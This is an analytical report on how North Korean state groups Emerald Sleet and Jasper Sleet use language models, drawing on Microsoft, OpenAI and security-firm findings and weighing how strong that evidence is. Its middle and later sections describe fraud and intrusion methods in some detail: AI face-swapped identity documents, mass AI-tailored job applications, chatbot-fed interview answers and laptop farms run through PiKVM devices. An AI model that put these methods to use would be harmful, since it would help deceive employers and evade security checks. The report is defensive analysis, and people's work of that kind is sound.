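# Microsoft Threat Intelligence on North Korean use of AI: Emerald Sleet and Jasper Sleet

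## How Microsoft tracks North Korean groups and learns of their AI use

Microsoft Threat Intelligence studies state hackers, criminals and fraudsters and publishes its findings. Its research on how groups working for the North Korean state use artificial intelligence deals mainly with large language models (LLMs), the systems that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to produce text or code in response to written requests. Microsoft published the first such study with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 February 2024. It covered five groups from four countries, including one from North Korea. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, published in June 2025, dealt with North Koreans who hold remote computing jobs under false names. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*, published in October 2026, ranks the country's most active groups by how far they have adopted AI.

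A threat actor is a group that carries out cyberattacks or fraud and that security researchers track under one name. Emerald Sleet, the North Korean threat actor in the 2024 study, is an espionage group. Its members email prominent experts on North Korea, posing as a university or a non-governmental organisation, and ask for their views. This is spear-phishing, the sending of deceptive messages written for a specific person or organisation. Often the group is after the reply itself, so an email with no malicious file can still succeed if the expert answers with thoughts on foreign policy towards North Korea.

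Jasper Sleet earns wages through remote IT work. North Korea has placed thousands of skilled IT workers in remote jobs abroad, and most of them work from North Korea, China or Russia while their employers believe they are somewhere else. They apply under stolen, rented or invented identities. A facilitator, someone outside North Korea who knowingly helps, may receive the employer's laptop and keep it running in a "laptop farm" so that the worker can operate it remotely. The pay goes to the North Korean government, which violates international sanctions, and some workers also steal data or extort their employers. The US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly employed such workers between 2020 and 2022. According to Microsoft, some of the deceived employers considered these workers among their most talented staff.

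### Names

Microsoft names threat actors after weather. The second word gives the country or the type of actor: Sleet for North Korea, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Blizzard for Russia. Microsoft explained when it introduced the scheme that the first word separates groups within a family that differ in their methods, infrastructure or aims. For a cluster of activity it is still investigating, Microsoft uses "Storm" and a four-digit number. According to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like ‘Pistachio Tempest’*, the number is a placeholder until Microsoft is highly confident of the group's origin or identity.

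Microsoft first tracked Jasper Sleet as Storm-0287. Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that uses fake employment and job lures, was still called Storm-1877 in June 2025 but had its new name by March 2026, when Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft* (2026). A new name of this kind reflects Microsoft's confidence and doesn't necessarily mean the group has changed.

Other companies use their own names for North Korean groups, and their groupings do not match Microsoft's exactly. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that Emerald Sleet, formerly Thallium, "overlaps with" the groups that other researchers call Kimsuky and Velvet Chollima, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same. When another firm reports something about Kimsuky, it probably concerns the people Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, but nobody outside the two firms can be sure. The name Jasper Sleet is looser still, since it covers activity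 from a whole labour programme. Microsoft says only that the workers "likely" come under a particular leadership structure.

### Where the evidence comes from

In its annual defence report, Microsoft (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals and 5.2 billion screened emails a day. Data on that scale helps analysts find and follow a group, but they need more specific information to learn what it does with AI.

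Microsoft and OpenAI produced the 2024 findings by combining their records. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states, and its analysts and automated systems continually compared the online identities and attack infrastructure each used. Once they had linked infrastructure to a known group, Microsoft gave OpenAI the information it had collected there, and OpenAI looked for matching accounts on its platform. When the companies found accounts, they could study the group's requests, and they disabled the accounts.

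This evidence of AI use is about as direct as it can be, because the provider holds the requests themselves. Microsoft still has to infer who made them and why. It attributes an account based on the infrastructure behind it, so a mistake there would carry over to every request from that account. Microsoft wrote that Emerald Sleet had generated content "likely" for use in spear-phishing. The qualifier is needed because a draft in a chatbot doesn't show that anyone sent the email. Outsiders can't check either inference, because Microsoft published no account numbers, infrastructure or request text.

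Microsoft sometimes learns of AI use from exposed files, which it finds by luck. In October 2024 it found a public repository containing photographs, résumés and working documents of suspected North Korean IT workers. Some of the photographs had been altered with AI. Such files are good evidence of what their owners had prepared, but identifying the owners is a judgement, and Microsoft qualifies the attribution with "suspected" and "potential". It also writes that the workers "appear to" steal identities and then use face-swapping software. A single repository can't show how common the practice is.

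Sign-in and customer records help establish who somebody is, but evidence that the person used AI has to come from elsewhere. If an employee who supposedly lives in the United States signs in from China an hour after signing in at home, one person cannot have made both connections. Microsoft calls this "impossible travel". A machine-learning system combines such weak signals to pick out suspect accounts, and Microsoft warns the customer once human analysts have confirmed a case. By June 2025 the company had also suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that it attributed to North Korean IT workers. But Microsoft cautions that a worker can match its list of warning signs without being North Korean.

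That leaves traces in the product, either in the code of a malicious program or in a file's metadata, the information software stores in the file about how it was made. The best example is from 2026, when Microsoft attributed more than 100 lure files to a North Korean group called Onyx Sleet. The files were made in August and September and contained details specific to each target. The metadata indicates that someone produced dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft called it "highly likely" that they came from an AI platform, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a news account of the October report. The timing rules out a person typing each file, but not a script that inserts names into a template, a technique much older than LLMs. The target-specific details are evidence against a template, though how strong depends on how much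 the texts differ.

Metadata can occasionally settle whether AI made a file. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026), a malware analysis that an AI agent carried out and wrote, found that two of five decoy documents carried "Content Credentials", a label that OpenAI signs to certify that ChatGPT made the file. This case is not Microsoft's and does not concern North Korea. The label identifies the tool but not the user, and an attacker who thinks to remove it can do so.

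Words such as "likely" therefore matter in Microsoft's claims, because they show how confident its analysts are. In Microsoft's October 2026 findings, as IntelFusions relays them, it is "highly likely" that Coral Sleet built one of its workflows with an AI development platform, "likely" that another group used AI in an attack on Rust software in August, and only "possible" that some voice and video from Emerald Sleet is AI-generated. US intelligence agencies assign percentages to similar words in their common writing standard, where "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95. Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 reports give no such ranges, so a reader can rank the claims but has no basis for assigning them percentages.

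### What Microsoft cannot see

A group that runs a model on its own computer sends no requests to a provider, so the provider has no record of that work and the method used in 2024 can't detect it. In August 2026 the security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had been using Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running language models locally, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter*. Genians learned of this by tracking the servers that controlled one of the group's campaigns and analysing their logs for months. It also found tools for searching the group's own documents with AI, text-to-speech software and frameworks for building AI agents. Some of this is evidence of preparation more than of use, since a downloaded framework may go unused.

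A second gap is the use of other companies' services. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported for the Associated Press that every case in the first study involved models belonging to Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft disclosed this limit, saying it had found no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely". Readers could easily mistake this for a statement about all LLMs. If Emerald Sleet was also using a chatbot whose maker shared no data, the study would have missed that use.

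Polished writing alone is the weakest evidence of AI use. Microsoft's companion publication of February 2024, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, linked attackers' use of AI to "an influx of perfectly written emails", and in 2025 the company credited AI with the disappearance of grammatical errors from the IT workers' résumés. Both claims may well be right, but a fluent colleague or a paid editor can also produce clean English.

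Microsoft undercounts AI use when groups run models locally or when AI providers don't report what they see. It would overcount if it assumed that every well-written email was produced with AI, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The principles of 2024 and Microsoft's interests

With the first study Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hackers, state-run manipulation campaigns and the criminal syndicates it tracks:

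- Act against misuse. When Microsoft detects such an actor using its own AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access.
- Notify other providers. When it detects the use of another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can verify the finding and act under its own policies.
- Collaborate. It will regularly exchange information with others about the AI use it detects.
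- Be transparent. It will inform the public about what it has done under the principles, including the nature and extent of the use it has detected within its own systems, "as appropriate".

The second promise is the most concrete, and it partly addresses the problem of other companies' services. Under it, Microsoft must send data to other providers, but they don't have to send any back. The fourth lets Microsoft decide what is appropriate to publish. None of the promises sets a deadline or gives outsiders the right to check whether Microsoft is keeping them.

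That discretion matters because Microsoft has money at stake, both as a seller of security products and as a part-owner of OpenAI. The companion publication of February 2024 promoted Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security analysts, and cited a trial by Microsoft's own economists in which users were 44 percent more accurate. The Jasper Sleet report directs readers to Microsoft's Entra, Defender and Purview products. The two companies put Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its total. Microsoft's security business gains when attackers look formidable, while its stake in OpenAI gains when ChatGPT looks like modest help to them. The commercial pressure on any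 one finding is therefore hard to predict, and it need not favour exaggeration.

Critics raised the matter on the day the first study was published. In Bajak's story, Gary McGraw, who has long worked in computer security and helped found the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why the company did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". The article includes no answer from Microsoft. No university or independent laboratory could have read Emerald Sleet's requests, which is a good reason to want providers to publish what their records show. But this doesn't answer McGraw's complaint, which was about what Microsoft builds and sells rather than whether its findings were true. Microsoft's interests probably affect which cases it reports more than the individual facts. It described the 2024 cases as a sample that it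 believed best represented the techniques the industry should track.

### Uplift, adoption and novelty

Uplift, adoption and novelty are easily confused in this subject. Uplift is how much more a group achieves with AI than it would have without it. Adoption is how widely the group uses AI in its work, regardless of the effect on its results. Novelty is whether the group uses a technique that attackers had not used before.

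Suppose a group that has always used a translator to write its phishing emails now has an LLM write all of them. The group has fully adopted AI for this task, but the technique isn't new, because deceptive emails are decades old. If the group sends as many emails as before and as many people fall for them, the only uplift is the money saved on the translator's wages.

In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that they had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques. OpenAI wrote the same day that GPT-4 offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what tools without AI could already do. The four-stage scale of October 2026 measures adoption rather than the novelty of techniques or how much AI adds to attackers' capabilities, so a group could reach the top of it without contradicting either statement.

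## What Emerald Sleet used language models for

To get replies from experts on North Korea in 2023, Emerald Sleet had to know which experts were worth approaching, which institution's name would get a reply, and how scholars write to each other. Microsoft reported that the group also used spear-phishing to compromise its targets, which takes some technical skill.

Kimsuky used language models to help with tasks it already knew how to do without AI. Genians, a South Korean security firm, writes that the group has sent such emails to people in policy, academia and diplomacy for many years.

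### The four uses

Microsoft described each kind of request in a sentence or two and published none of the answers, so readers can only infer what the group received from what it asked for.

The first step in such an operation is choosing targets, and Emerald Sleet asked LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts on North Korea, especially those concerned with defence or the country's nuclear weapons. A search engine would find much the same names, because think tanks list their staff and policy experts sign their articles. Someone also had to check the model's answers, since chatbots of that period often invented people and affiliations. Using LLMs probably saved the group a few hours, or less if it already had its own list.

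Emerald Sleet also used LLMs to draft text that Microsoft thought was probably for spear-phishing emails to regional experts. Without an LLM, the group's members could have written the emails themselves, paid a translator or borrowed from genuine documents. Genians found that Kimsuky had often used papers stolen in one attack as bait in another. Even so, drafting is plausibly where an LLM helped most. The operation depended on experts believing that they were corresponding with a colleague, and a model can keep up that tone over many messages in a language the writer knows poorly. But Microsoft gave no figures for how many experts replied before or after the group began using LLMs, so outsiders can't tell how much the better prose helped.

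The group also asked about software flaws that were already public, such as CVE-2022-30190, known as "Follina". This flaw in a Windows support tool let a malicious document run commands on the reader's computer. It became public at the end of May 2022, and Microsoft released a fix that June. By 2023 anyone could read detailed explanations of it for free. An LLM can make these explanations easier to follow, and in 2026 Microsoft wrote that models make this research more efficient than doing it by hand, though it did not say by how much. Turning an explanation into a working attack still takes more work, and Follina was useful only against computers that lacked the fix.

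The remaining requests were for basic scripting and troubleshooting. One task was to write a script that detects certain user events on a computer, and others involved web technologies. The models probably returned short pieces of code and explanations of errors, which a programmer could also get from manuals, online forums or a colleague. System administrators make the same kinds of requests every day, so a provider that saw only these would have had little reason to suspect a spy. The companies therefore had to start from infrastructure that Microsoft had already linked to the group.

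OpenAI's companion post, published the same day, listed the same four uses. It described the experts and organisations as working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, a broader group than the North Korea specialists Microsoft described. Its main addition was OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4 was of limited use to attackers. Neither company said how many accounts or requests it had found. The two companies disabled all the accounts they had linked to the group.

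### The other groups in the 2024 study

Emerald Sleet's requests were closely tied to its current work, whereas Microsoft described the Russian and Chinese groups as exploring what the technology could do. Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, which may relate to the war in Ukraine. Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, asked for help with translation and with commands that attackers use after breaking in. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used LLMs much like a search engine. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

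The Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, used LLMs in the way most similar to Emerald Sleet. It had them write phishing emails, including one meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. But it also tried to get code that would evade detection and asked how to disable antivirus software. Microsoft reported no such requests from Emerald Sleet. It also reported no refusals, as most of the North Korean group's requests were too ordinary for a model to refuse.

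### Nine labels for AI misuse

Security researchers describe how an attacker works in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. In a 2024 study, Microsoft proposed nine TTPs that involve LLMs and applied four of them to Emerald Sleet.

| Label | What it covers | Groups to which Microsoft applied it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | Emerald Sleet, Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
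| LLM-supported social engineering | Help with translation and communication | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm |
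| LLM-aided development | Building programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining the code an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round protections such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Making and modifying tools, planning operations | None |

Four of the nine labels are not based on an actual case, because Microsoft drew the list partly from misuse it had observed and partly from misuse it thought possible. It was working with MITRE, an American non-profit, to add the labels to two public catalogues. ATT&CK describes attackers' methods in general, and ATLAS covers threats to AI systems. Microsoft wanted a common vocabulary so that companies could track the same kind of misuse together and develop defences against it.

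The labels needed more work before they could be used that way. Charcoal Typhoon also used LLMs to research vulnerabilities, but Microsoft classified this as reconnaissance, so Emerald Sleet is the only group with the vulnerability label. Microsoft gave the Chinese groups two labels that are not among the nine, one for operational commands and one for technical translation. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore easily classify it differently. The labels also don't show how much a group used LLMs, so Emerald Sleet would have received the same four whether it made four requests or four thousand.

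### An old sighting and some new code

In March 2026 Microsoft again described Emerald Sleet using LLMs to research public vulnerabilities. The passage gives no date for this research, but it almost certainly repeats the 2024 finding, since it cites the same flaw, uses nearly the same words and credits the same collaboration with OpenAI. TechNadu's *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management* nevertheless placed the research in the previous month. A reader of that article would think that Emerald Sleet was using LLMs in 2026 to research a flaw almost four years old.

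Researchers who track the group as Kimsuky have found more recent evidence. *Disclosing new PebbleDash based tools by Kimsuky*, daily.dev's summary of research on the group's malware, reports that a new backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer) called HelloDoor contains LLM-generated comments, which are notes that explain code. Kim (2026), in *Kimsuky (APT43)*, also noted traces of LLM-written code in this set of tools. If the attribution is right, the group had moved from asking for help with basic scripts to using AI on the malware itself. The comments don't show how much of the program the model wrote.

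Kim's list of other names for Kimsuky includes Microsoft's name Ruby Sleet but not Emerald Sleet. Some of these findings, like some of the August 2026 research, may therefore be about a group other than the one Microsoft tracks as Emerald Sleet.

### Local AI tools and possible synthetic voices

Genians analysed logs from servers used in a campaign it calls Operation GitPower. Kimsuky's members also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI, so the logs recorded the attackers' own work, in places including their keystrokes and the text they copied.

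Genians found traces of the three programs for running models locally, some of which suggest more than a download. The firm found the pair of key files that Ollama creates when someone first starts it. In the GPT4All folder, it found a database that appears when a user sets the program up to answer questions from a collection of documents. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the collection for relevant passages, and the model bases its answer on them. Msty had left an installer and the component that runs models. Genians did not identify the documents or report any questions the group asked about them.

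The group had also collected software libraries for adding language models to its own programs. Some were frameworks for AI agents, which plan steps and use tools, and others connected programs to OpenAI's commercial models. The collection included Korean-language tutorials on the same subjects. Genians considered this a strong sign that the group was developing an AI tool for a specific purpose, but it reported no finished tool and found no sign that the group was training its own models. Its more cautious conclusion, that the group was still learning how to use existing AI in its attacks, matches the evidence better.

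The logs also show that Kimsuky was still using ChatGPT. One operator typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's Defender security software, put it through Google Translate, and pasted the English into a ChatGPT window. Genians repeated the translation and got exactly the same sentence. This is the strongest single piece of evidence in the research. The request resembles the troubleshooting of 2024, and it suggests that disabling accounts that year had not kept the group off the service permanently.

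Another text reads like a request to a chatbot, asking for a thorough check of whether some material exposed wallet details and passwords. Genians found no record of anyone submitting it. The writer kept North Korean spellings even when correcting other mistakes, which helps with attribution. A method of disguising files also helps, because Genians had already seen it in a Kimsuky campaign described in its February 2024 report.

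The evidence that AI wrote the group's bait documents is weaker. Genians points to polished layouts, emoji in headings and two English-language files created on different days in March 2026, both within a minute after 5 a.m. Both files' metadata lists python-docx, a library for creating Word documents with code. This suggests that a scheduled script assembled the files, but it doesn't establish that a language model wrote the text.

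Genians, which promotes its own detection product in the same publication, wrote that the group's ways of breaking in had not changed significantly. In 2024 Emerald Sleet used LLMs mostly to prepare its approach to targets. The tools on the servers might make more difference later in an operation, because a model that searches documents could help the group sort through what it had already stolen. Reading stolen files takes skilled people a long time, so the potential gain is larger than for drafting an email. Genians said the group could use a model this way but did not report seeing it do so.

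The logs also contained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which transcribes recordings and could be used on stolen calls or meetings. TechRadar wrongly described it as text-to-speech software. The mistake matters because text-to-speech software would have given some support to Microsoft's October 2026 finding of possible AI-generated voice and video from Emerald Sleet, while a transcription tool gives none. IntelFusions gives no target, date or purpose for that finding. A convincing AI-generated voice would let the group impersonate academics by telephone as well as email, though on the published evidence it may never have used one.

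## How Jasper Sleet's IT workers use AI to get and keep jobs

A Jasper Sleet worker has to convince recruiters, background checkers and then colleagues, often for months, whereas Emerald Sleet's emails only had to convince one expert during a correspondence. AI can therefore help Jasper Sleet with many more tasks. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that the group uses AI to "get hired, stay hired, and misuse access at scale". In October, according to IntelFusions, Microsoft put the group on the top stage of its new scale.

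This section follows a composite programmer, because no published case covers every stage in detail. The programmer lives in Shenyang, a city in north-east China, and applies for a software job at an American company while claiming to live in Florida. Microsoft mostly sees the scheme from outside, but other investigators have watched it from within. Nisos, a US firm that investigates employment fraud, received an application from a suspected North Korean in June 2025. According to its report *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, Nisos worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* draws on recordings that workers made of their own video calls. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a new recruit through her first three weeks. McKenzie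 had talked their way into the two workspaces that the recruit's team used on Slack, an office messaging service.

Recorded Future says only that the workers it tracks overlap with Jasper Sleet. Those workers and the Nisos applicant also used two of the same internet addresses, which belong to Astrill, a virtual private network (VPN) that hides a user's location. Many customers share such addresses, so this doesn't prove they are one team, but the two firms' findings may not be fully independent.

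### A stolen identity with a new face

The IT worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that the team Nisos infiltrated paid brokers between $20 and $200 per item and tested whether the social security numbers were valid. A chatbot can't supply a valid number that belongs to a real person with a clean record. At this stage, workers mainly use AI to put their own faces on other people's identity documents.

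The best evidence for this is the repository that Microsoft found in October 2024. Besides the photographs and résumés, it held:

- the workers' email accounts
- accounts for VPNs and for virtual private servers, which are rented remote computers
- accounts on LinkedIn, GitHub, Upwork, TeamViewer, Telegram and Skype
- playbooks on stealing identities and on bidding for freelance jobs
- digital wallet details and suspected payments to facilitators
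- a sheet tracking the work each person had done and the pay received.

These are the records of a working business, and AI accounts for a small part of them. Microsoft concluded that the workers appeared to use AI tools such as Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen employment and identity documents. The name and number on such a document are genuine, and the photograph matches the person who will appear on camera. The document should therefore pass if a recruiter compares it with the applicant's face, but not if someone compares it with the issuing authority's photograph.

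The workers also used AI to move their portraits into more professional settings. One pair of pictures that Microsoft published shows the same person outdoors and then in an office building. Two of the résumés used different versions of one photograph. A competent user of ordinary photo-editing software could have done all this, so AI probably mainly reduced the time and skill needed. Reusing a photograph is risky for the workers, because a recruiter who compares the two résumés can catch them without knowing that AI was involved.

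By March 2026 Microsoft had also seen workers ask AI platforms for lists of names that suited a particular culture and for matching email address formats. Its example was a request for 100 Greek names. Invented names seem to be plentiful anyway. McKenzie found a workbook with about 1,200 identities across eight countries, all of them women and nearly all born between 1995 and 1998. The birthdays were filled in hundreds of rows ahead of the names. A separate tab held the identification numbers, bank details and credit scores of three real American women.

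### From job advert to application

Workers give their personas a history by building profiles on LinkedIn and on GitHub, where programmers display their code. McKenzie's team used several ChatGPT conversations to create one persona's university, home address and timed five-minute introduction for interviews. The team generated employment histories with a fixed prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies", which makes the histories hard for a North American employer to check. People came up with that rule, and ChatGPT made it easy to apply to one persona after another.

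Microsoft reported in March 2026 that workers use AI tools to extract and summarise the skills required in job adverts, then adjust their false identities to match. Recorded Future found a customised version of ChatGPT that turned any job description into a senior engineer's résumé. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) shows that the applicant to the firm applied to be its lead AI architect with a résumé that repeated the job advert, including the phrase "emerging agentic AI technologies". Many honest applicants now use chatbots to do the same, so the close match was weak evidence of fraud. The candidate's claim to have used tools in years before they existed, reported in Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, was a better clue.

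AI probably helps the scheme most by letting workers send more applications. The 22 workers in the team Nisos infiltrated sent at least 166,893 applications in roughly nine months, or about 28 per worker per day. Tailoring that many by hand would leave little time for interviews, let alone a job. Recorded Future saw workers send 60 or more a day, sometimes applying for the same job under several names and keeping track in spreadsheets.

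Applying for jobs at that volume leaves traces, which Microsoft described in April 2026 after finding them in the records of Workday, a widely used program for hiring and managing staff. When somebody applies through a company's careers page, the page sends Workday a series of requests to open an account, upload a résumé and validate the application. Honest applicants generate these requests too, but Microsoft noticed several outside accounts, linked to infrastructure it already attributed to Jasper Sleet, making them in a consistent, repeating pattern. An employer who looks for this pattern can catch the programmer before scheduling an interview. The pattern isn't evidence of AI, though, because a simple script or a person with a fixed routine would also produce it.

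### Who speaks at the interview

In June 2025 Microsoft wrote that the workers were "experimenting" with voice-changing software. In March 2026 it reported that they had used such software in interviews to mask their accents, and that this let them pass as Western candidates. It did not say how many interviews there were or how many led to an offer.

Microsoft had not itself seen workers combine AI voice and AI video by June 2025, but it thought the combination could replace the people who stand in for them at interviews. A worker who only changes their voice must show their real face or arouse suspicion by keeping the camera off, and one who only swaps their face still has an accent. Workers have therefore paid facilitators to attend interviews for them or to sell them access to established accounts. Using a convincing face and voice together could save them that fee, though they would still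 need a facilitator to receive the laptop.

The FBI was already warning by January 2025 that workers used face-swapping in video interviews, according to Recorded Future. In March 2026 Microsoft listed live voice alteration and deepfake video, which lays a synthetic face over the real one, among the methods it had observed threat actors in general using. Its specific example from Jasper Sleet still involved only the voice.

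Investigators who got inside these operations found that workers used AI in interviews mostly to supply answers. Nisos found workers who laid a transparent ChatGPT window over the video call so they could read from it while appearing to look at the interviewer. They also practised their accents with training apps. In Recorded Future's videos, workers use software to transcribe the interviewer's question, paste it into ChatGPT and read out the reply, often word for word and even when it is wrong.

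Nisos suspected that its own applicant, who kept looking away from the camera, was using a chatbot, so it asked how a made-up recent hurricane had affected the candidate's home in Florida. The candidate began with "How can I say?", a phrase they had also used to open other answers that couldn't be scripted, and then reported minor rain and wind. Eye movements and a stock phrase are weak evidence of a chatbot, but the answer showed that the candidate was lying about Florida, whether or not they used AI.

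The IT workers also still used other people to speak for them. In the Nisos case, American helpers, whom the team called "natives", sat in front of the camera for some interviews while a worker fed them technical answers. McKenzie's team divided its members into developers, who did the technical work, and callers, who attended interviews and client meetings. The new recruit, who went by Jasmine, was a caller picked for her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but within days the team had her meet a client's chief executive.

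A team with voice software good enough to replace people would have little reason to do this. One team may not be representative of a programme with thousands of workers, and this one may have wanted women for other reasons, since all its new personas were female. Still, a voice changer only alters how speech sounds, so it doesn't help someone follow a fast question or make small talk. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued together in July, also says that workers are increasingly likely to use other people for interviews, and even for meetings in person. So far, that is the opposite of what Microsoft thought AI might bring about. Employers who have heard about deepfakes and now insist on live checks may have made real stand-ins more useful.

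### Background check and laptop

After a job offer, the IT worker depends more on people than on software. A facilitator helps get the false identity through online background-check services. The workers in the Nisos case served as references for one another's personas. They obtained driver's licences through state websites, had them sent to American helpers, and digitally changed the photographs to match whoever would attend the interview or the drug test. Some helpers received $300 for taking a drug test. The workers had recruited them on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often looking for people short of money.

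The employer then ships a laptop to what it believes is the programmer's home. The facilitator who lives there either forwards it abroad or adds it to a laptop farm, signs in and installs remote-control software. Nisos sent its applicant a specially prepared laptop and saw through the camera what looked like a closet full of machines. About 20 of the roughly 40 devices on the network belonged to the farm.

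The laptops were controlled through PiKVMs, small devices that plug into a computer and carry its screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet, even before the operating system starts. Security software has trouble noticing a PiKVM because it needs no program on the laptop. But according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026), the security firm Huntress found one attached to an employee's computer at a financial company that August. Days later, the employee had added a device that can feed outside video into Zoom as if it came from a webcam. A worker abroad could use that to appear to be sitting at the laptop.

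### Daily work and pay

Microsoft reported in March 2026 that the workers also use AI after they are hired, to translate messages, keep a consistent tone with colleagues, answer technical questions and write pieces of code. Microsoft acknowledged that honest employees do the same every day. The deception is that these workers lie about who they are. Recorded Future found workers setting up customised versions of ChatGPT for their new jobs.

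It is difficult to distinguish AI's help from other people's. Nisos found three arrangements: an American posed as the employee while a North Korean did the work, usually for half the pay each; a North Korean did both; or a North Korean acted as the employee and hired a third party to do the tasks. One worker described by Recorded Future got help with assignments from somebody on Telegram, who mentioned they would be away for a birthday. On McKenzie's team, a man who billed clients for work on the login software Auth0 told colleagues he had no experience with it. Either a chatbot or a colleague who knew the product might have made that possible.

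Some workers give themselves away by taking on too many jobs. Recorded Future saw one manage at least four identities at once, with interviews for one persona clashing with meetings for another. The workers tended to put new jobs ahead of existing ones, and managers complained about unexplained absences. AI can write an apology for a missed meeting, but the worker has still missed it. In one recording, a manager praises a worker's code but criticises their communication.

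To collect the pay, a facilitator opens or lends a bank account, keeps a share and sends the rest on, often as cryptocurrency. AI has almost no part in this. The closest example Recorded Future found was workers using Google Translate to prepare excuses for being paid into personal accounts. Employers can also catch the scheme when pay is being set up, because Microsoft has seen new hires enter their payroll details in Workday from infrastructure it had already linked to Jasper Sleet.

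### What the figures count

Microsoft's reports contain three figures that convey the size of the problem, and none of them isolates the effect of AI.

The finding that more than 300 US companies had employed these workers covers 2020 to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the scheme reached that size almost entirely without it. The figure is a useful baseline for measuring what chatbots added, but nobody has published a later count of the same kind. Microsoft says security researchers have since detected thousands of workers, but this is a count of people rather than companies, and better detection would raise it even if the number of workers stayed the same.

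The second figure comes from a January 2025 US indictment of two North Koreans and three facilitators, whose scheme ran from 2018 to 2024. They found work at 64 or more companies and earned at least $866,255 from ten of them, an average of about $87,000 each. That total excludes what the other companies paid, and estimating the rest from these ten would mean assuming they were typical.

The third figure, the 3,000 suspended email accounts, measures Microsoft's enforcement. One worker may hold many accounts, and opening another takes minutes.

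Estimates for the whole programme are much larger. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* reports a US Treasury estimate of nearly $800 million for 2024. The UN and the Treasury may have counted differently, so the gap between their estimates is not evidence that the programme grew, whether because of AI or anything else.

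The Nisos figures also indicate where AI helps. The team's 166,893 applications led to more than 21,000 interviews, according to TechRadar's *'These actors are no longer relying solely on traditional cybercrime'*, and to 76 offers, or roughly one for every 2,200 applications and every 280 interviews. (Nisos gives 0.35 percent as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that number fits the share of interviews.) The interview count works out to more than three a day for each worker, so it probably includes short screening calls. Even so, about one application in eight got past the first filter, and nearly all of those failed later. AI seems to have been most useful for the part of the process that was easiest to pass. But because applications take almost no effort, the team could tolerate a very low success rate and still average more than three offers for each of its 22 workers.

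### Why the defences rarely look for AI

Most of the defences Microsoft recommends involve checking the employee's story for contradictions that better AI-written text doesn't remove, such as a laptop in the wrong country or a face that doesn't match a document. Screening for AI-written text would cast suspicion on the many honest applicants who use chatbots, and it would miss a caller like Jasmine, whose voice is real.

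Live video comes closest to a test for AI. Microsoft tells employers to see a candidate on camera several times, keep recordings, and ask the person to hold up identity documents. Deepfake software often fails when an object passes in front of the face, so holding up a document may expose a synthetic face as well as a false document. But the video calls are mainly meant to ensure that the same person appears each time. The June 2025 guidance recommends using software that looks for AI-altered images only after an employer has identified a suspect, as one step in working out who the person is.

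Impossible-travel alerts don't go off if the programmer does everything through a laptop in Florida, because all the sign-ins come from Florida. They go off after lapses, such as opening work email directly from a computer in China. Such lapses seem to be common, since Microsoft reported a spike in these alerts during new hires' first months.

Microsoft's machine-learning system helps detect workers who make smaller mistakes. Microsoft's list of warning signs includes remote-control software installed as soon as the laptop arrives, a Chinese phone number shared by several accounts, and activity outside the team's normal hours. These are signs of someone working remotely under a false name, whether or not they use a chatbot.

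Once an employer is fairly sure it has hired one of these workers, Microsoft advises treating the case as an insider risk, a threat from someone with authorized access. Resetting the password, as a company would if it had been stolen, doesn't help because the company gave it to the worker. A small, trusted group should quietly find out what data the worker can reach and who else may be involved, because a hasty dismissal could warn accomplices in the same company. The group also needs to find out early what the worker could have copied, in case of extortion.

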